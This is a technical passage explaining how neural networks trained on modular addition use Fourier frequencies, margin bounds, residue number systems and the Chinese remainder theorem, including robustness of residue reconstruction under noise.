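McCracken and colleagues describe their derivation as a heuristic, and it uses two approximations that are not strict bounds. The parabola 2π²x² lies above the true value of 1 − cos(2πx), so it overstates the lead. The short form of Stirling's approximation understates the gamma function and so overstates the risk of failure. At these sizes, the second error is much larger. With the exact gamma function, the risk for n = 113 is about 3% with five frequencies and below 1% with six, so the theorem requires slightly more frequencies than necessary.

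The model also assumes that all frequencies have the same amplitude, that each wave peaks exactly at a + b, and that there is no noise. Real networks only approximate the first two conditions. In a Pizza-type network, if a pair of inputs produces a weak signal at one or two frequencies, the network effectively has fewer frequencies for that pair.

A composite modulus adds another risk, which the volume calculation does not include. If n = 10,000 and all nine frequencies happen to be even, integers 5,000 apart get identical scores and the margin is zero. The chance of this is only 1 in 512, so the estimate still holds.

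Assuming random frequencies is probably too pessimistic. McCracken and colleagues trained networks from 100,000 random starting points and found that every frequency was about equally common, but certain combinations were rarer than chance would predict. With a modulus of 91, a network that has learned frequency 2 is less likely to have also learned frequency 1 or 4. Such pairs combine badly because a wrong answer close to the peak at one frequency is at most twice as far from the peak at double that frequency. Two of the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network are similarly related, since 42 is three times 14, but the network's margin with equal weights is still 0.48 per frequency. The theorem would require 11 random frequencies for an even chance of reaching that margin.

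Corollary 4.8 applies the theorem to probabilities. If m is a fixed multiple of ln n, the margin δm is also proportional to ln n. Networks convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them, so a wrong answer gets at most e^(−δm) times the probability of the correct one. This bound is a negative power of the modulus n, so it shrinks as n grows. But there are n − 1 wrong answers, and their combined probability is only small if δm is larger than ln n. With six frequencies, n = 113 and a margin of 0.6, a single wrong answer could still have 55% of the correct answer's probability. Networks can compensate with larger weights. Multiplying all the scores by 20 reduces the 55% to 0.0006%.

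### Why the largest margin still needs every frequency

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* seems to contradict this by proving that the network with the largest possible margin uses every frequency. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is an odd prime modulus. Their one-hot inputs (lists with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere) go directly to the hidden layer, without an embedding.

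Larger weights always give a larger margin, so the question only makes sense with a limit on the weights. The limit in this proof is unusual. Take the length of each neuron's vector of weights, cube it, and add the results for all neurons; the total must not exceed 1. Under this limit, the largest margin that a network can guarantee for every input is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

Any network that achieves it has only single-frequency neurons and at least one neuron for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

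The cube matters because the network's scores also grow with the cube of its weights (two factors from the squared activation, one from the output weight). Shifting weight budget from one frequency to another therefore leaves the total strength of the waves, W, unchanged. The correct answer scores W however the network divides it. As in the example with 13 integers, the wrong answers' scores have a fixed sum, and the division only affects how evenly that sum is spread among them. The margin is largest when all the wrong answers score the same.

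A network needs every frequency to give all wrong answers exactly the same score. The scores then form a single spike at the correct answer, and a spike contains all frequencies in equal strength. Each neuron supplies only one frequency, so a network with no neurons for one of the frequencies can't produce the spike.

For p = 113, the margins under the same budget are:

| Frequencies used, with equal weights | Margin |
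|---|---|
| Any single one | 0.0015 W |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 W |
| All 56 | 1.01 W |

The first five frequencies raise the margin by a factor of more than 300, and the remaining 51 only double it. So a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough for a useful margin, while the full set is the best use of a fixed weight budget. McCracken and colleagues write that their theorem also recovers the result that the full set is optimal. In their model, however, each new frequency is added at full strength and doesn't count against a weight budget, so the comparison under a fixed budget is the stronger argument.

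The optimal network also avoids the false peaks at 2a and 2b from the previous section, which appear when a and b share input weights. With separate weights for a and b, eight neurons per frequency can produce a pure cosine of a + b − c.

### How many frequencies trained networks use

Trained networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs do use the full set of frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* reports that networks with 500 neurons and a modulus of 71 spread their neurons almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. This happens with squared activations and the cubed penalty, and also with ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a case the proof doesn't cover. In their follow-up paper, He and colleagues found the same even spread over all seven frequencies for a modulus of 15. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to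 sums of more than two numbers, and a network that adds four numbers mod 47 again used every frequency.

Networks with trainable embeddings use far fewer frequencies, usually three to seven according to McCracken and colleagues. They also ran the most direct comparison, training networks of 1,024 neurons per layer on moduli n from 59 to 66 with the same learning rate and weight penalty. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer made this number much smaller.

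| Network | Modulus | Available | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, one-hot, one hidden layer | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| *Fourier Circuits*, one-hot, one hidden layer, four inputs | 47 | 23 | 23 |
| *Feature emergence*, one-hot, one hidden layer | 71 | 35 | 35 |
| Yip and colleagues, trainable embedding | 59 | 29 | mostly 3–5 |
| Nanda and colleagues, trainable embedding | 113 | 56 | 5 |

McCracken and colleagues measured how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. They trained multilayer perceptrons with embeddings on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and two types of transformer on moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. In all three architectures, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very closely.

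One weakness of the fit is that, for the perceptrons, two other settings changed with the modulus, and either could influence the number of frequencies. The number of neurons was always eight times the modulus, and weight decay was 10,000 times weaker at the largest modulus than at the smallest. Separate tests with widths from 128 to about 8,200 neurons address part of this concern. Wider networks tended to learn fewer frequencies, but the number stayed within logarithmic limits at every width.

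The agreement with the theorem's exact values is weaker evidence. McCracken and colleagues note that for δ = 0.156 and a success probability of ρ = 0.5, the formula reduces to m > ln n. For moduli of 89 and 91 this gives about 4.5, which matches the number of frequencies their networks learned. But raising the success probability to 0.9 would raise the prediction to 6.1, and they acknowledge they don't know which values describe real networks. The theorem also can't be used to predict what training will produce, because it applies equally to the one-hot networks, which learn n/2 frequencies anyway.

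Not every frequency in the weights matters for the answers. In one network that McCracken and colleagues examined, two groups of four neurons each combined several related frequencies, and deleting either group hardly changed the accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures reliance on frequencies more directly, in networks with two hidden layers and a modulus of 31. It ranks the 15 input frequencies by their strength in the first layer, then keeps or removes the top ones and records the accuracy. Both versions of the network depend on a small set of frequencies, but the version whose training rule equalizes the neurons' learning signals relies on more frequencies than the other. The number of frequencies a network relies on therefore depends on how it learns as well as on its architecture.

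### What remains unexplained

Nobody has yet explained why an embedding or a second layer reduces the number of frequencies so sharply. McCracken and colleagues, who identified the change, leave open whether the training process differs or the networks learn something else.

One plausible explanation is that an embedding supplies the same vectors to all neurons, so a frequency that grows in the embedding becomes stronger for every neuron at once. In a one-hot network with a single hidden layer, each neuron has its own input weights and can learn a frequency independently. Like an embedding, the first hidden layer of a deeper network supplies shared inputs to the layers after it, which could explain the effect of depth.

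*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers some indirect support. It analyses a two-layer network with squared activations, which first learns the frequencies that are strongest in the input encoding. A one-hot encoding contains all frequencies equally, so it favours none. But this result concerns the order in which the network learns frequencies, not how many it learns in the end, and the encoding is fixed in advance, whereas an embedding changes during training.

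Deeper networks learn fewer frequencies, yet they have larger margins and lower loss. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the later layers repeat the first layer's computation and so correct its errors, similar to an error-correcting code. They present the mathematical form of this idea as a conjecture.

How many neurons each frequency needs is also an open question. Theorem 4.7 assumes perfect cosines and doesn't cover how many neurons it takes to produce them. The known constructions give only sufficient numbers. For squared activations, eight neurons per frequency are enough to add two numbers. The corresponding formula in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* is 2^(2k − 1) for k numbers, which gives 32 for three and 128 for four, and the paper notes that this may be more than necessary. For ReLU, the proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers any choice of non-zero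 frequencies but doesn't give a finite number of neurons.

Trained networks don't show a clear pattern either. McCracken and colleagues describe one group of 14 neurons whose phases form a neat grid, but they see such grids only about half the time and don't know what causes them. With a modulus of 66, frequencies 22 and 33 need substantially fewer neurons than the others. Their periods are 3 and 2, so the integers fall on only three points of the circle for frequency 22 and two for frequency 33. Other frequencies that divide 66 don't show the same reduction, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

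## Residue number systems and the Chinese remainder theorem

A circle of period 3 represents only an integer's remainder after division by 3. Some computer programs do all their arithmetic on such remainders. A residue number system writes each integer as a list of remainders, called residues, after division by several whole numbers, called moduli. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that a suitable list of residues identifies the integer. McCracken and colleagues argue that trained networks add in roughly this way. The resemblance is close for some moduli but much weaker for prime ones.

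### Two residues that identify one integer in 91

With the moduli 7 and 13, the integer 10 becomes the pair (3, 10), because it leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Neither residue is enough by itself. Between 0 and 90, thirteen integers leave the remainder 3 when divided by 7:

3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38, 45, 52, 59, 66, 73, 80, 87

Seven integers leave the remainder 10 when divided by 13:

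10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75, 88

Only 10 is on both lists.

The theorem applies when every two moduli are coprime, meaning they have no common factor except 1. If M is the product of the moduli, each combination of residues belongs to exactly one integer from 0 to M − 1.

Each integer from 0 to 90 has a different pair of residues modulo 7 and 13. If two integers have the same pair, their difference is a multiple of both 7 and 13, and therefore of 91, because 7 and 13 are coprime. Two different integers from 0 to 90 differ by at most 90, so they cannot have the same pair. There are 7 × 13 = 91 possible pairs, so each pair belongs to exactly one of the 91 integers.

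A weighted sum recovers an integer from its residues modulo 7 and 13. The number 78 has the residues (1, 0), and 14 has the residues (0, 1), so an integer from 0 to 90 with the residues (r, s) is the remainder of 78r + 14s after division by 91. For (3, 10), the sum is 234 + 140 = 374 = 4 × 91 + 10, so the integer is 10.

### Addition without carries

Adding 38 and 45 in decimal notation requires a carry, because 8 + 5 is 13 and the 1 has to move to the tens. In residues mod 7 and mod 13, 38 is (3, 12) and 45 is (3, 6). The first residues add up to 6, and the second add up to 18, which is 5 mod 13. The result, (6, 5), is the pair for 83. The two calculations are independent, so a machine can do both at the same time. On circles of periods 7 and 13, the same sum is two separate rotations.

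Multiplication also works residue by residue. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (Kouya, 2026) uses this to multiply matrices of very precise numbers. One small example in the paper is 9 × 8 − 7 × 6 − 5 × 4 with the moduli 5, 7 and 9. The residues of the result are 0, 3 and 1, and the only integer between −157 and 157 with these residues is 10.

At realistic sizes, a single entry of the matrix product can need nearly 500 bits, or about 150 decimal digits. Kouya's program can compute it with 23 moduli of about 21 bits each. The integer result is exact as long as no small calculation rounds and the product of the moduli is more than twice the result's largest possible absolute value. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits of precision raises the number of moduli from 99 to 194. The number of moduli grows in proportion to the number of digits, and so to the logarithm of the range. The number of frequencies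 in trained networks likewise grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

The range matters especially for multiplication. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) gave neural networks residues as inputs for several kinds of modular arithmetic. As the encoding grew, addition became easier and multiplication became harder. The paper attributes this partly to the encoding, since multiplication may involve large intermediate results. The product of two numbers below p can be almost as large as p², so residues that uniquely identify the inputs may not uniquely identify their product.

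### Moduli with common factors

Moduli that share a factor still work, but they distinguish fewer integers than the product of the moduli. With the moduli 6 and 10, the integers 7 and 37 both have the residues (1, 7). Two integers share all their residues exactly when their difference is a multiple of every modulus. The smallest positive difference of this kind is the least common multiple of the moduli, which is 30 here.

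The range of 6 and 10 is therefore 30, although their product is 60. The other 30 pairs of residues never occur. An integer with the residues (1, 4), for example, would have to be both odd and even. If no two moduli share a factor, the least common multiple is the product, as in the theorem.

The same rule applies to circles with whole-number periods. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 distinguish only 10 integers, because the residue mod 10 determines the residues mod 2 and mod 5. The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in Llama3.1-8B distinguish only 100 integers, even though their product is 10,000.

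### Which number is larger?

Residues make addition easy but comparison hard. With moduli 7 and 13, the pair for 12 is (5, 12) and the pair for 78 is (1, 0), so the smaller number has the larger residues. When two decimal numbers have the same length but different first digits, the first digit shows which is larger, but no residue indicates size in this way. Starting from (3, 10), which represents 10, raising the first residue by one gives (4, 10), which represents 88, and raising the second by one instead gives (3, 11), which represents 24.

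The usual way to compare two integers is to reconstruct them from their residues first. To determine whether a result is negative, Kouya's program also has to reconstruct it and then check whether it lies in the upper half of the range.

A sum that exceeds the range is equally hard to notice, because the residues don't show that it has wrapped round. With the moduli 7 and 13, 60 + 50 gives the pair (5, 6), which is also the pair for 19, because 110 is 91 + 19. A network that stores integers only on short-period circles has the same weakness, so it needs another measure of size to add large numbers.

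### Ties and narrow margins

A network that adds cosines can treat residues much as the two lists above do. On a range of 91, the circle of period 7 has frequency 13, and the circle of period 13 has frequency 7. The table shows the scores of the correct answer and four wrong ones when the correct sum is 10.

| Candidate | Residues for 7 and 13 | Score, period 7 | Score, period 13 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
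| 10 (correct) | 3, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 24 | 3, 11 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| 23 | 2, 10 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 11 | 4, 11 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| 17 | 3, 4 | 1.00 | −0.97 | 0.03 |

On the circle of period 7, the score clearly separates residue 3 from every other residue, but all thirteen integers with that residue tie at 1. On the circle of period 13, seven integers tie. Each circle alone therefore has a margin of zero. Their sum has a margin of 0.11, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 24 and 87.

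Adding the scores is a soft intersection of the two residue classes (a residue class is the set of integers that share a residue). A strict intersection would reject all four wrong candidates equally, while the sum gives them partial credit for being close. For example, candidate 11, which is in neither class, scores far more than 17, which is in one.

With a prime modulus, by contrast, no wrong answer ties with the correct one at any frequency, so there are no residue classes to intersect. Adding frequencies only widens the tiny margin that a single frequency already provides.

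When the modulus is composite, some frequencies give several integers the same angle. For a modulus of 91, nine of the 45 distinct frequencies do this because they are multiples of 7 or 13. The other 36 give all 91 integers different angles.

Frequencies that produce ties can have a smaller margin than frequencies that don't. Frequencies 1 and 40 produce no ties, and their combined margin is 0.22, about twice that of periods 7 and 13. The circle of period 13 limits the margin of the exact residue system, because 24 has the correct residue modulo 7 and is only one step from the correct residue modulo 13. With frequencies 1 and 40, every wrong answer is at least moderately far from the peak on one circle or somewhat far on both.

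### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks trained on a composite modulus would learn the Chinese remainder theorem itself. Their early results seemed to support this, since the networks favoured frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency, along with several that don't produce exact residue classes. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency, so they proposed a looser version, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, to cover both.

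The looser version replaces residue classes, which group theory calls cosets, with approximate cosets. An exact coset occurs, for example, at frequency 11 with a modulus of 66. This frequency has period 6, so it maps the integers from 0 to 65 to six points, with 11 integers at each. The integers 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on share a point and form an exact coset.

With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the same frequency has a period of about 6.09. Six steps now fall 5.4° short of a full turn. The integers 0, 6, 12 and 18 no longer coincide but lie next to one another on the circle, and a run of such neighbours is an approximate coset. In general, an approximate coset around c is the set

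c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d (mod n)

where k₁ and k₂ set its length. The step size d is the number of integer steps that moves a point to the adjacent position on the circle. For a frequency f that is coprime to the modulus n, it is the number for which f × d leaves the remainder 1 after division by n. Frequency 11 and modulus 67 give d = 61, since 11 × 61 = 671 is one more than ten times 67. Going 61 steps forward on a cycle of 67 is the same as going 6 steps back.

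A neuron that computes a cosine and replaces negative values with zero responds to nearly the same sets of integers whether the modulus is 66 or 67. With a modulus of 66, a cosine of frequency 11 is positive on three of the six exact cosets, which together contain 33 integers. With a modulus of 67, it is positive on a single approximate coset, also of 33 integers. The activations are equal within each exact coset but fall off gradually from the centre of the approximate coset.

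McCracken and colleagues also describe how a network could apply the theorem exactly. Each residue class would have one neuron, with a bias that keeps it at zero unless the sum belongs to that class. For a modulus of 91, this takes 13 neurons for the residues mod 13 and 7 for the residues mod 7. Each neuron adds to the scores of all candidate answers in its class, and only the correct answer gets a contribution from both moduli.

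Their approximate algorithm keeps this outline but drops the requirement that the frequencies divide the modulus. It uses random frequencies, and the number of them is proportional to log n. Each frequency has neurons with different phases, which identify different approximate cosets containing the answer. McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm because Clock and Pizza networks can both implement it, though they compute their cosines differently.

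McCracken and colleagues prove that every cosine neuron in the first layer is active only on an approximate coset. This result is weaker than it sounds because it follows almost directly from the definition. An approximate coset can be an arc of any length, and a cosine is always positive on an arc. They acknowledge that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem and say that this is why most of their paper tests whether neurons are sinusoidal.

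The tests support that assumption well. In multilayer perceptrons with one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of learning rates and weight penalties when fitted sine waves replaced the input to each neuron's non-linear function. For the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b, because those layers already contain terms like the ones in the final scores.

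### What the factors of the modulus change

If networks used residue classes wherever possible, they should learn different frequencies for a composite modulus than for a prime one. McCracken and colleagues report two results that support different conclusions about this.

With a modulus of 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, all their architectures learned frequencies with exact cosets more often than others. They call this strong evidence for the approximate theorem, because it suggests that networks tend towards computing something like the exact one. But in their experiment with 100,000 random starting points, the frequencies were just as evenly distributed for 91, which is 7 × 13, as for the prime 89, and multiples of 7 or 13 were no more common than other frequencies. They also call this strong evidence, because it suggests that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus has factors.

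The same hypothesis can predict both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one only if it includes conditions for when each occurs. The size of the factors may explain the difference. With a modulus of 66, frequencies 22 and 33 have very few points on the circle and need fewer neurons, whereas the exact cosets for a modulus of 91 still leave 7 or 13 points. The two experiments also differed in architecture and training settings, so factor size may not be the only cause.

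The even distribution could also explain part of the early observation about single exact frequencies. For a modulus of 91, one in five frequencies has exact cosets, so a network that picks four or five frequencies at random will have about one of these on average. This is roughly what led McCracken and colleagues to give up the exact hypothesis.

One of their networks for a modulus of 91 combines both kinds of frequency. Its main groups of neurons have frequencies 35, 25 and 8. Frequency 35 is a multiple of 7, so it puts the integers on 13 points and identifies the residue mod 13. None of the three provides the residue mod 7 that the exact Chinese remainder theorem would require.

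Yet the other two frequencies separate the remaining candidates just as a circle of period 7 would. Consecutive integers with the same residue mod 13 are 13 steps apart, and at frequency 8, 13 steps turn the point through one and one-seventh circles. The seven tied candidates therefore lie at seven evenly spaced points. Frequency 25 spaces them just as evenly, in a different order. With equal weights, the three frequencies have a margin of 0.59.

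The strongest wrong answer in this network is 44 steps from the correct one and has a different residue mod 13. It scores high because it is fairly close to the peak at all three frequencies. A calculation with exact residues would have eliminated it on the residue mod 13 alone.

### Cosets or representations

The approximate theorem is also meant to settle an older disagreement about networks that learn groups other than modular addition, such as permutations (the ways of rearranging a list), where the order of the two inputs matters.

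Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, described these networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. In their account, a network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix of c. The score is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix of abc⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab.

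For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane, and this score becomes 2cos(ω(a + b − c)). Each frequency is a separate representation. Chughtai and colleagues call a representation faithful if it gives every group element its own matrix. With a faithful representation, only the correct answer gets the highest score. Every non-zero frequency is faithful when the modulus is prime, but the nine frequencies that have ties for a modulus of 91 are not faithful.

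Chughtai and colleagues tested the account on the 120 permutations of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores, and keeping only that part reduced the test loss by 70%. Which representations a network learned varied between random starting points.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron they examined took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one). In one typical design, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation sends 1 to 5, and the contributions from the two inputs cancel exactly if it does. Twenty-four of the 120 permutations pass this test, so, like a residue, it leaves many candidates. The 25 tests of this kind, one for each pair of starting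 and ending positions, together identify the permutation.

This is closer to the Chinese remainder theorem than anything in a network for a prime modulus, because the network intersects sets of tied candidates. McCracken and colleagues take it as support for their view and conjecture that networks for all groups learn coset circuits or approximate versions of them. They have tested only modular addition and rely on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations.

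McCracken and colleagues also object to a detail of the representation account. If embeddings contained rotation matrices, all the relevant weights would lie between −1 and 1. In networks trained with small batches, about 5% of the embedding weights were outside this range, and some were larger than 2. They suggest that the embeddings instead hold scaled projections of the matrices, which would also explain why neurons of the same frequency have different phases. They note that such projections are compatible with networks learning representations.

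The two accounts therefore differ little for modular addition. Both lead to the same cosine scores, and both treat each frequency as a unit. They overlap even for permutations, because the test for whether a permutation sends 1 to 5 is one entry of its permutation matrix, which consists of one of the standard representations plus a constant.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both earlier accounts missed much of the networks' internal structure. It combines them into one explanation and tests it by using it to prove guarantees about each network's performance. The proofs succeed for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others don't fit the explanation.

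### Whether the name fits a prime modulus

The Chinese remainder theorem is useful because it replaces one large problem with several smaller ones. Addition mod 91 becomes addition mod 7 and addition mod 13. A prime modulus can't be split this way. With a modulus of 113, the circle for frequency 14 has the same 113 points as the circle for frequency 1, in a different order, and adding on it is just as hard.

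Residues for coprime moduli always identify the integer, and leaving out one modulus always leaves ties. With a prime modulus, however, the benefit of more frequencies depends on which ones the network has, so Theorem 4.7 gives only a probability of reaching a certain margin.

The two systems are still similar in two ways. In both, a fairly small number of components, proportional to the logarithm of the range, is enough. And when the noise exceeds the margin of a single frequency, a network with a prime modulus cannot in practice distinguish between several nearby candidates on each circle. The network then has sets of candidates to intersect, as a residue number system does, although their size depends on the noise and their edges are blurred. McCracken and colleagues also compare networks' tendency to avoid related frequencies, such as 7 and 14, to the requirement that moduli be coprime.

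So the name describes a resemblance in how the components combine, and doesn't mean that networks compute residues. He and colleagues describe the same process as a majority vote, which doesn't suggest that the modulus is factored and applies equally well to prime and composite moduli.

The name has a firmer basis in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026), which describes the networks' algorithm as a multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem. The task is to add lists of numbers entry by entry, all mod the same prime p. Pairs (x, y) mod 5 show why exact classes exist here even though 5 is prime. A component that depends on x + y mod 5 gives the same value to five of the 25 pairs. A second component that depends on x + 2y mod 5 also has five-way ties, but the two values together identify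 a single pair. However, the moduli are equal instead of coprime, so this is an extension of the classical theorem.

### Prime Fourier Embeddings

Residues can also be part of the input from the start. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, encode each integer with circles whose periods are powers of primes, then test whether a network relies on the primes that the theorem says it needs. For a prime p, the features of an integer a are

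cos(2πa/p^j) and sin(2πa/p^j), for j = 1, 2, …, 6

So the prime 7 has circles with periods 7, 49, 343 and so on up to 117,649. The full set covers the 16 primes from 3 to 59, which makes 192 features per integer. Hwang and colleagues leave out 2 because the sine for period 2 is zero at every integer. Training doesn't change these features.

A small two-layer network processes the features of each prime separately, using the same weights for all primes. A second network then combines the results and scores the possible answers. After training, Hwang and colleagues set all features of one prime to zero and measured how much accuracy on unseen pairs fell.

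The first experiment used addition modulo a single prime. The input included between 4 and 16 primes, and the upper limit on the numbers ranged from 100 to 4,000. Removing the prime that served as the modulus reduced accuracy by 54 to 93 percentage points (the abstract gives a slightly narrower range, 60 to 92). Removing any other prime had little effect. With up to eight primes in the input, the average drop was indistinguishable from zero in most configurations. With ten or more, it was between 3 and 9 points.

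The second experiment tested the theorem more directly, with ten composite moduli from 15 to 385. Each was a product of two or three different primes from 3, 5, 7 and 11, and the input contained all eight primes from 3 to 23. To compute (13 + 15) mod 21, for example, a network needs only the residues of 28 modulo 3 and 7. These are 1 and 0, and the only integer from 0 to 20 with both residues is 7.

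Networks learned all the composite tasks perfectly once the inputs ranged up to at least 500. Removing a prime factor of the modulus lowered accuracy by between 29 and 88 points on average. Removing primes that do not divide the modulus had no measurable effect in 77% of the configurations. Hwang and colleagues excluded the moduli 231 and 385 at the smallest input range because two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the sum never wraps around.

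If a perfectly accurate network loses the residue mod 3 and has only the residues for the other factors, three answers remain possible, so it can be right at most about a third of the time. Its accuracy should then fall by at least about 67 points, and by more for larger primes. A drop as small as 29 points means that the network was less accurate to begin with or could get some of the missing information elsewhere, for instance from the longer periods of other primes. Hwang and colleagues report that networks rely less on the factors for three-factor moduli at the smallest input range, where the inputs are barely larger than the modulus or even smaller than it.

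As a control, Hwang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the same features but used a fixed random permutation to break the link between primes and groups of features. Removing the group labelled with the relevant prime now lowered accuracy by 10 to 55 points, and removing any other group lowered it by 14 to 46. They conclude that the clear separation in the original networks depends on the prime structure and doesn't arise in every network that learns modular addition. The control can't show much more than that, because the permutation spreads the information about each prime over several groups before training begins.

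All the experiments used a single random seed, 42, and the paper gives no error bars. The pattern holds across tasks, with 35 configurations tested in the first experiment and 50 in the second, but the paper doesn't measure how much it would vary between training runs of the same task.

The design also limits how far the results apply to ordinary networks. The features already contain the residues, and the first part of the network can't mix different primes. The experiments therefore show that training selects the right residues when they are available, but not that a network would discover residues on its own. McCracken and colleagues found that frequencies were evenly distributed for a modulus of 91, which suggests that networks with trainable embeddings have no general tendency to discover them.

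## What happens when the angles are noisy

The Chinese remainder theorem gives the right integer only if every residue is correct. With the moduli 7 and 13, misreading the residues of 10 as (4, 10) instead of (3, 10) changes the answer to 88. A network that stores residues as angles can easily make this mistake. One residue step on a circle of period 7 is 51°, so an angle that is off by more than 26° is closer to a wrong residue. On a circle of period 13, an error of 14° is enough to cause a misreading.

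Reconstruction can tolerate such errors if it has redundancy, which means that most combinations of residues correspond to no integer in use. Redundancy can come from using only part of the range or from choosing moduli with a common factor, but both methods reduce the number of integers that can be represented.

### Why a small error gives a distant answer

The wrong answer 88 still has the correct residue mod 13. Integers that share this residue differ by a multiple of 13, so an error in the residue mod 7 alone moves the answer by at least 13, and an error in the residue mod 13 alone moves it by at least 7. With the moduli 7, 11 and 13, an error in a single residue moves the answer by at least 77. The error also can't be detected from the residues mod 7 and 13, because each of the 91 possible pairs belongs to some integer.

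The problem is easier to see if we plot each integer as a point, with its residue mod 7 as the first coordinate and its residue mod 13 as the second. The integers from 0 to 6 form a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (6, 6). At 7 the first residue returns to 0, so the integers from 7 to 12 form a new line from (0, 7) to (5, 12). The integer 13 is a single point at (6, 0). The next line, for 14 to 20, starts at (0, 1), directly beside the line for 0 to 6.

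If both residues are too high by the same amount, the point moves along its line and the answer is only slightly wrong. Unequal errors move the point towards another line, where the integers may be very different. Over the full range, the lines fill the grid, so an error of one in a single residue is enough to reach the next line.

### Using only part of the range

If the integers stop at 13, only the first three lines remain, and the difference between the two residues changes by at least 6 between any two of them. The misread pair (4, 10) no longer lies on any line. The nearest line is the one for 7 to 12, so the integer contains one full 7 and no full 13. The two residues then give 7 + 4 = 11 and 0 + 10 = 10. Their average is 10.5, so the answer is now 10.5 instead of 88, though it is still not exact.

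If neighbouring lines are d steps apart, this method works when the error in each residue is smaller than d/4. If each residue can be off by τ, their difference can be off by 2τ, and the nearest line is guaranteed to be correct only if 2τ is less than d/2. For 7 and 13 with integers up to 13, the limit is 1.5, so each residue can be off by one step.

*Towards Robustness in Residue Number Systems* (Xiao, Xia and Huo, 2016) uses such lines to illustrate the trade-off for the moduli 24 and 38. With 48 integers, the lines are 14 steps apart, and with 76, they are 10 apart. Continuing the construction up to the least common multiple, 456, gives the last two rows of this table.

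| Integers in use | Distance between lines | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | below 3.5 |
| 76 | 10 | below 2.5 |
| 192 | 4 | below 1 |
| 456 | 2 | below 0.5 |

The range grows in jumps because the tolerance falls only when a new line lands closer to an old one than any earlier line did. *Towards Robustness in Residue Number Systems* proves an exact formula for two moduli. *Robustness in Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2017) extends the geometry to any number of moduli. An integer's residues give a point in a box with one dimension per modulus. The integers still lie on parallel lines, and the tolerated error is still a quarter of the smallest distance between two lines.

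These theorems assume that a residue can't wrap round, so a residue of 0 modulo 7 may be read as 1 but never as 6. On a circle, however, an angle just below 0° is the same as one just below 360°, so noise can turn (0, 0), the pair for 0, into (6, 0), the pair for 13. If errors of one step can wrap round on both circles, the safe range for 7 and 13 shrinks from 14 integers to 12. Within that range, such errors can only confuse integers that differ by at most two.

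### A common factor among the moduli

Multiplying 7 and 13 by 10 gives the moduli 70 and 130. Their least common multiple is 910 and their product is 9,100, so only one in ten pairs of residues corresponds to an integer. In those pairs, both residues have the same last digit.

The integer 500 has the residues 10 and 110. Suppose noise changes them to 12 and 109. Their difference is 97, but in a valid pair it must be a multiple of 10, so it is rounded to 100. The next step is to find how many times each modulus fits into the integer. If 70 fits n₁ times and 130 fits n₂ times, then

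70n₁ − 130n₂ = 100

Within the range, the only solution is n₁ = 7 and n₂ = 3. The two estimates are 7 × 70 + 12 = 502 and 3 × 130 + 109 = 499, which average 500.5.

This is the robust Chinese remainder theorem. If the moduli have greatest common factor M and are coprime after division by M, the theorem guarantees the correct quotients n₁, n₂ and so on as long as every residue is off by less than M/4. The error in the answer is then no larger than the largest residue error. For 70 and 130, M is 10 and the limit is 2.5. Errors of +3 and −3 exceed this limit. They change the residues of 500 to 13 and 107, whose difference of 94 rounds to 90 instead of 100. The quotients change to 5 and 2, and the answer drops from 500 to 365.

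A common factor protects against large mistakes but not small ones, so a "robust" result may not be exact. If both residues of 500 are too high by 2, they become 12 and 112, which is the valid pair for 502, and no method can detect the error from the residues alone. Storing only multiples of 10 and rounding the final answer to the nearest multiple can give exact integers, but it leaves only 91 of them, as many as with 7 and 13.

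The moduli don't all need to share one large factor. *Multi-Stage Robust Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Xiao, Xia and Wang, 2013) considers the moduli 70, 75, 80 and 90, whose greatest common factor is only 5. It proves that the error tolerance depends on the factor that each modulus shares with a chosen reference modulus. With 90 as the reference, the shared factors are 10, 15 and 10, so the method tolerates errors below 2.5, twice the limit that the overall factor of 5 would give.

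### Different amounts of noise on different circles

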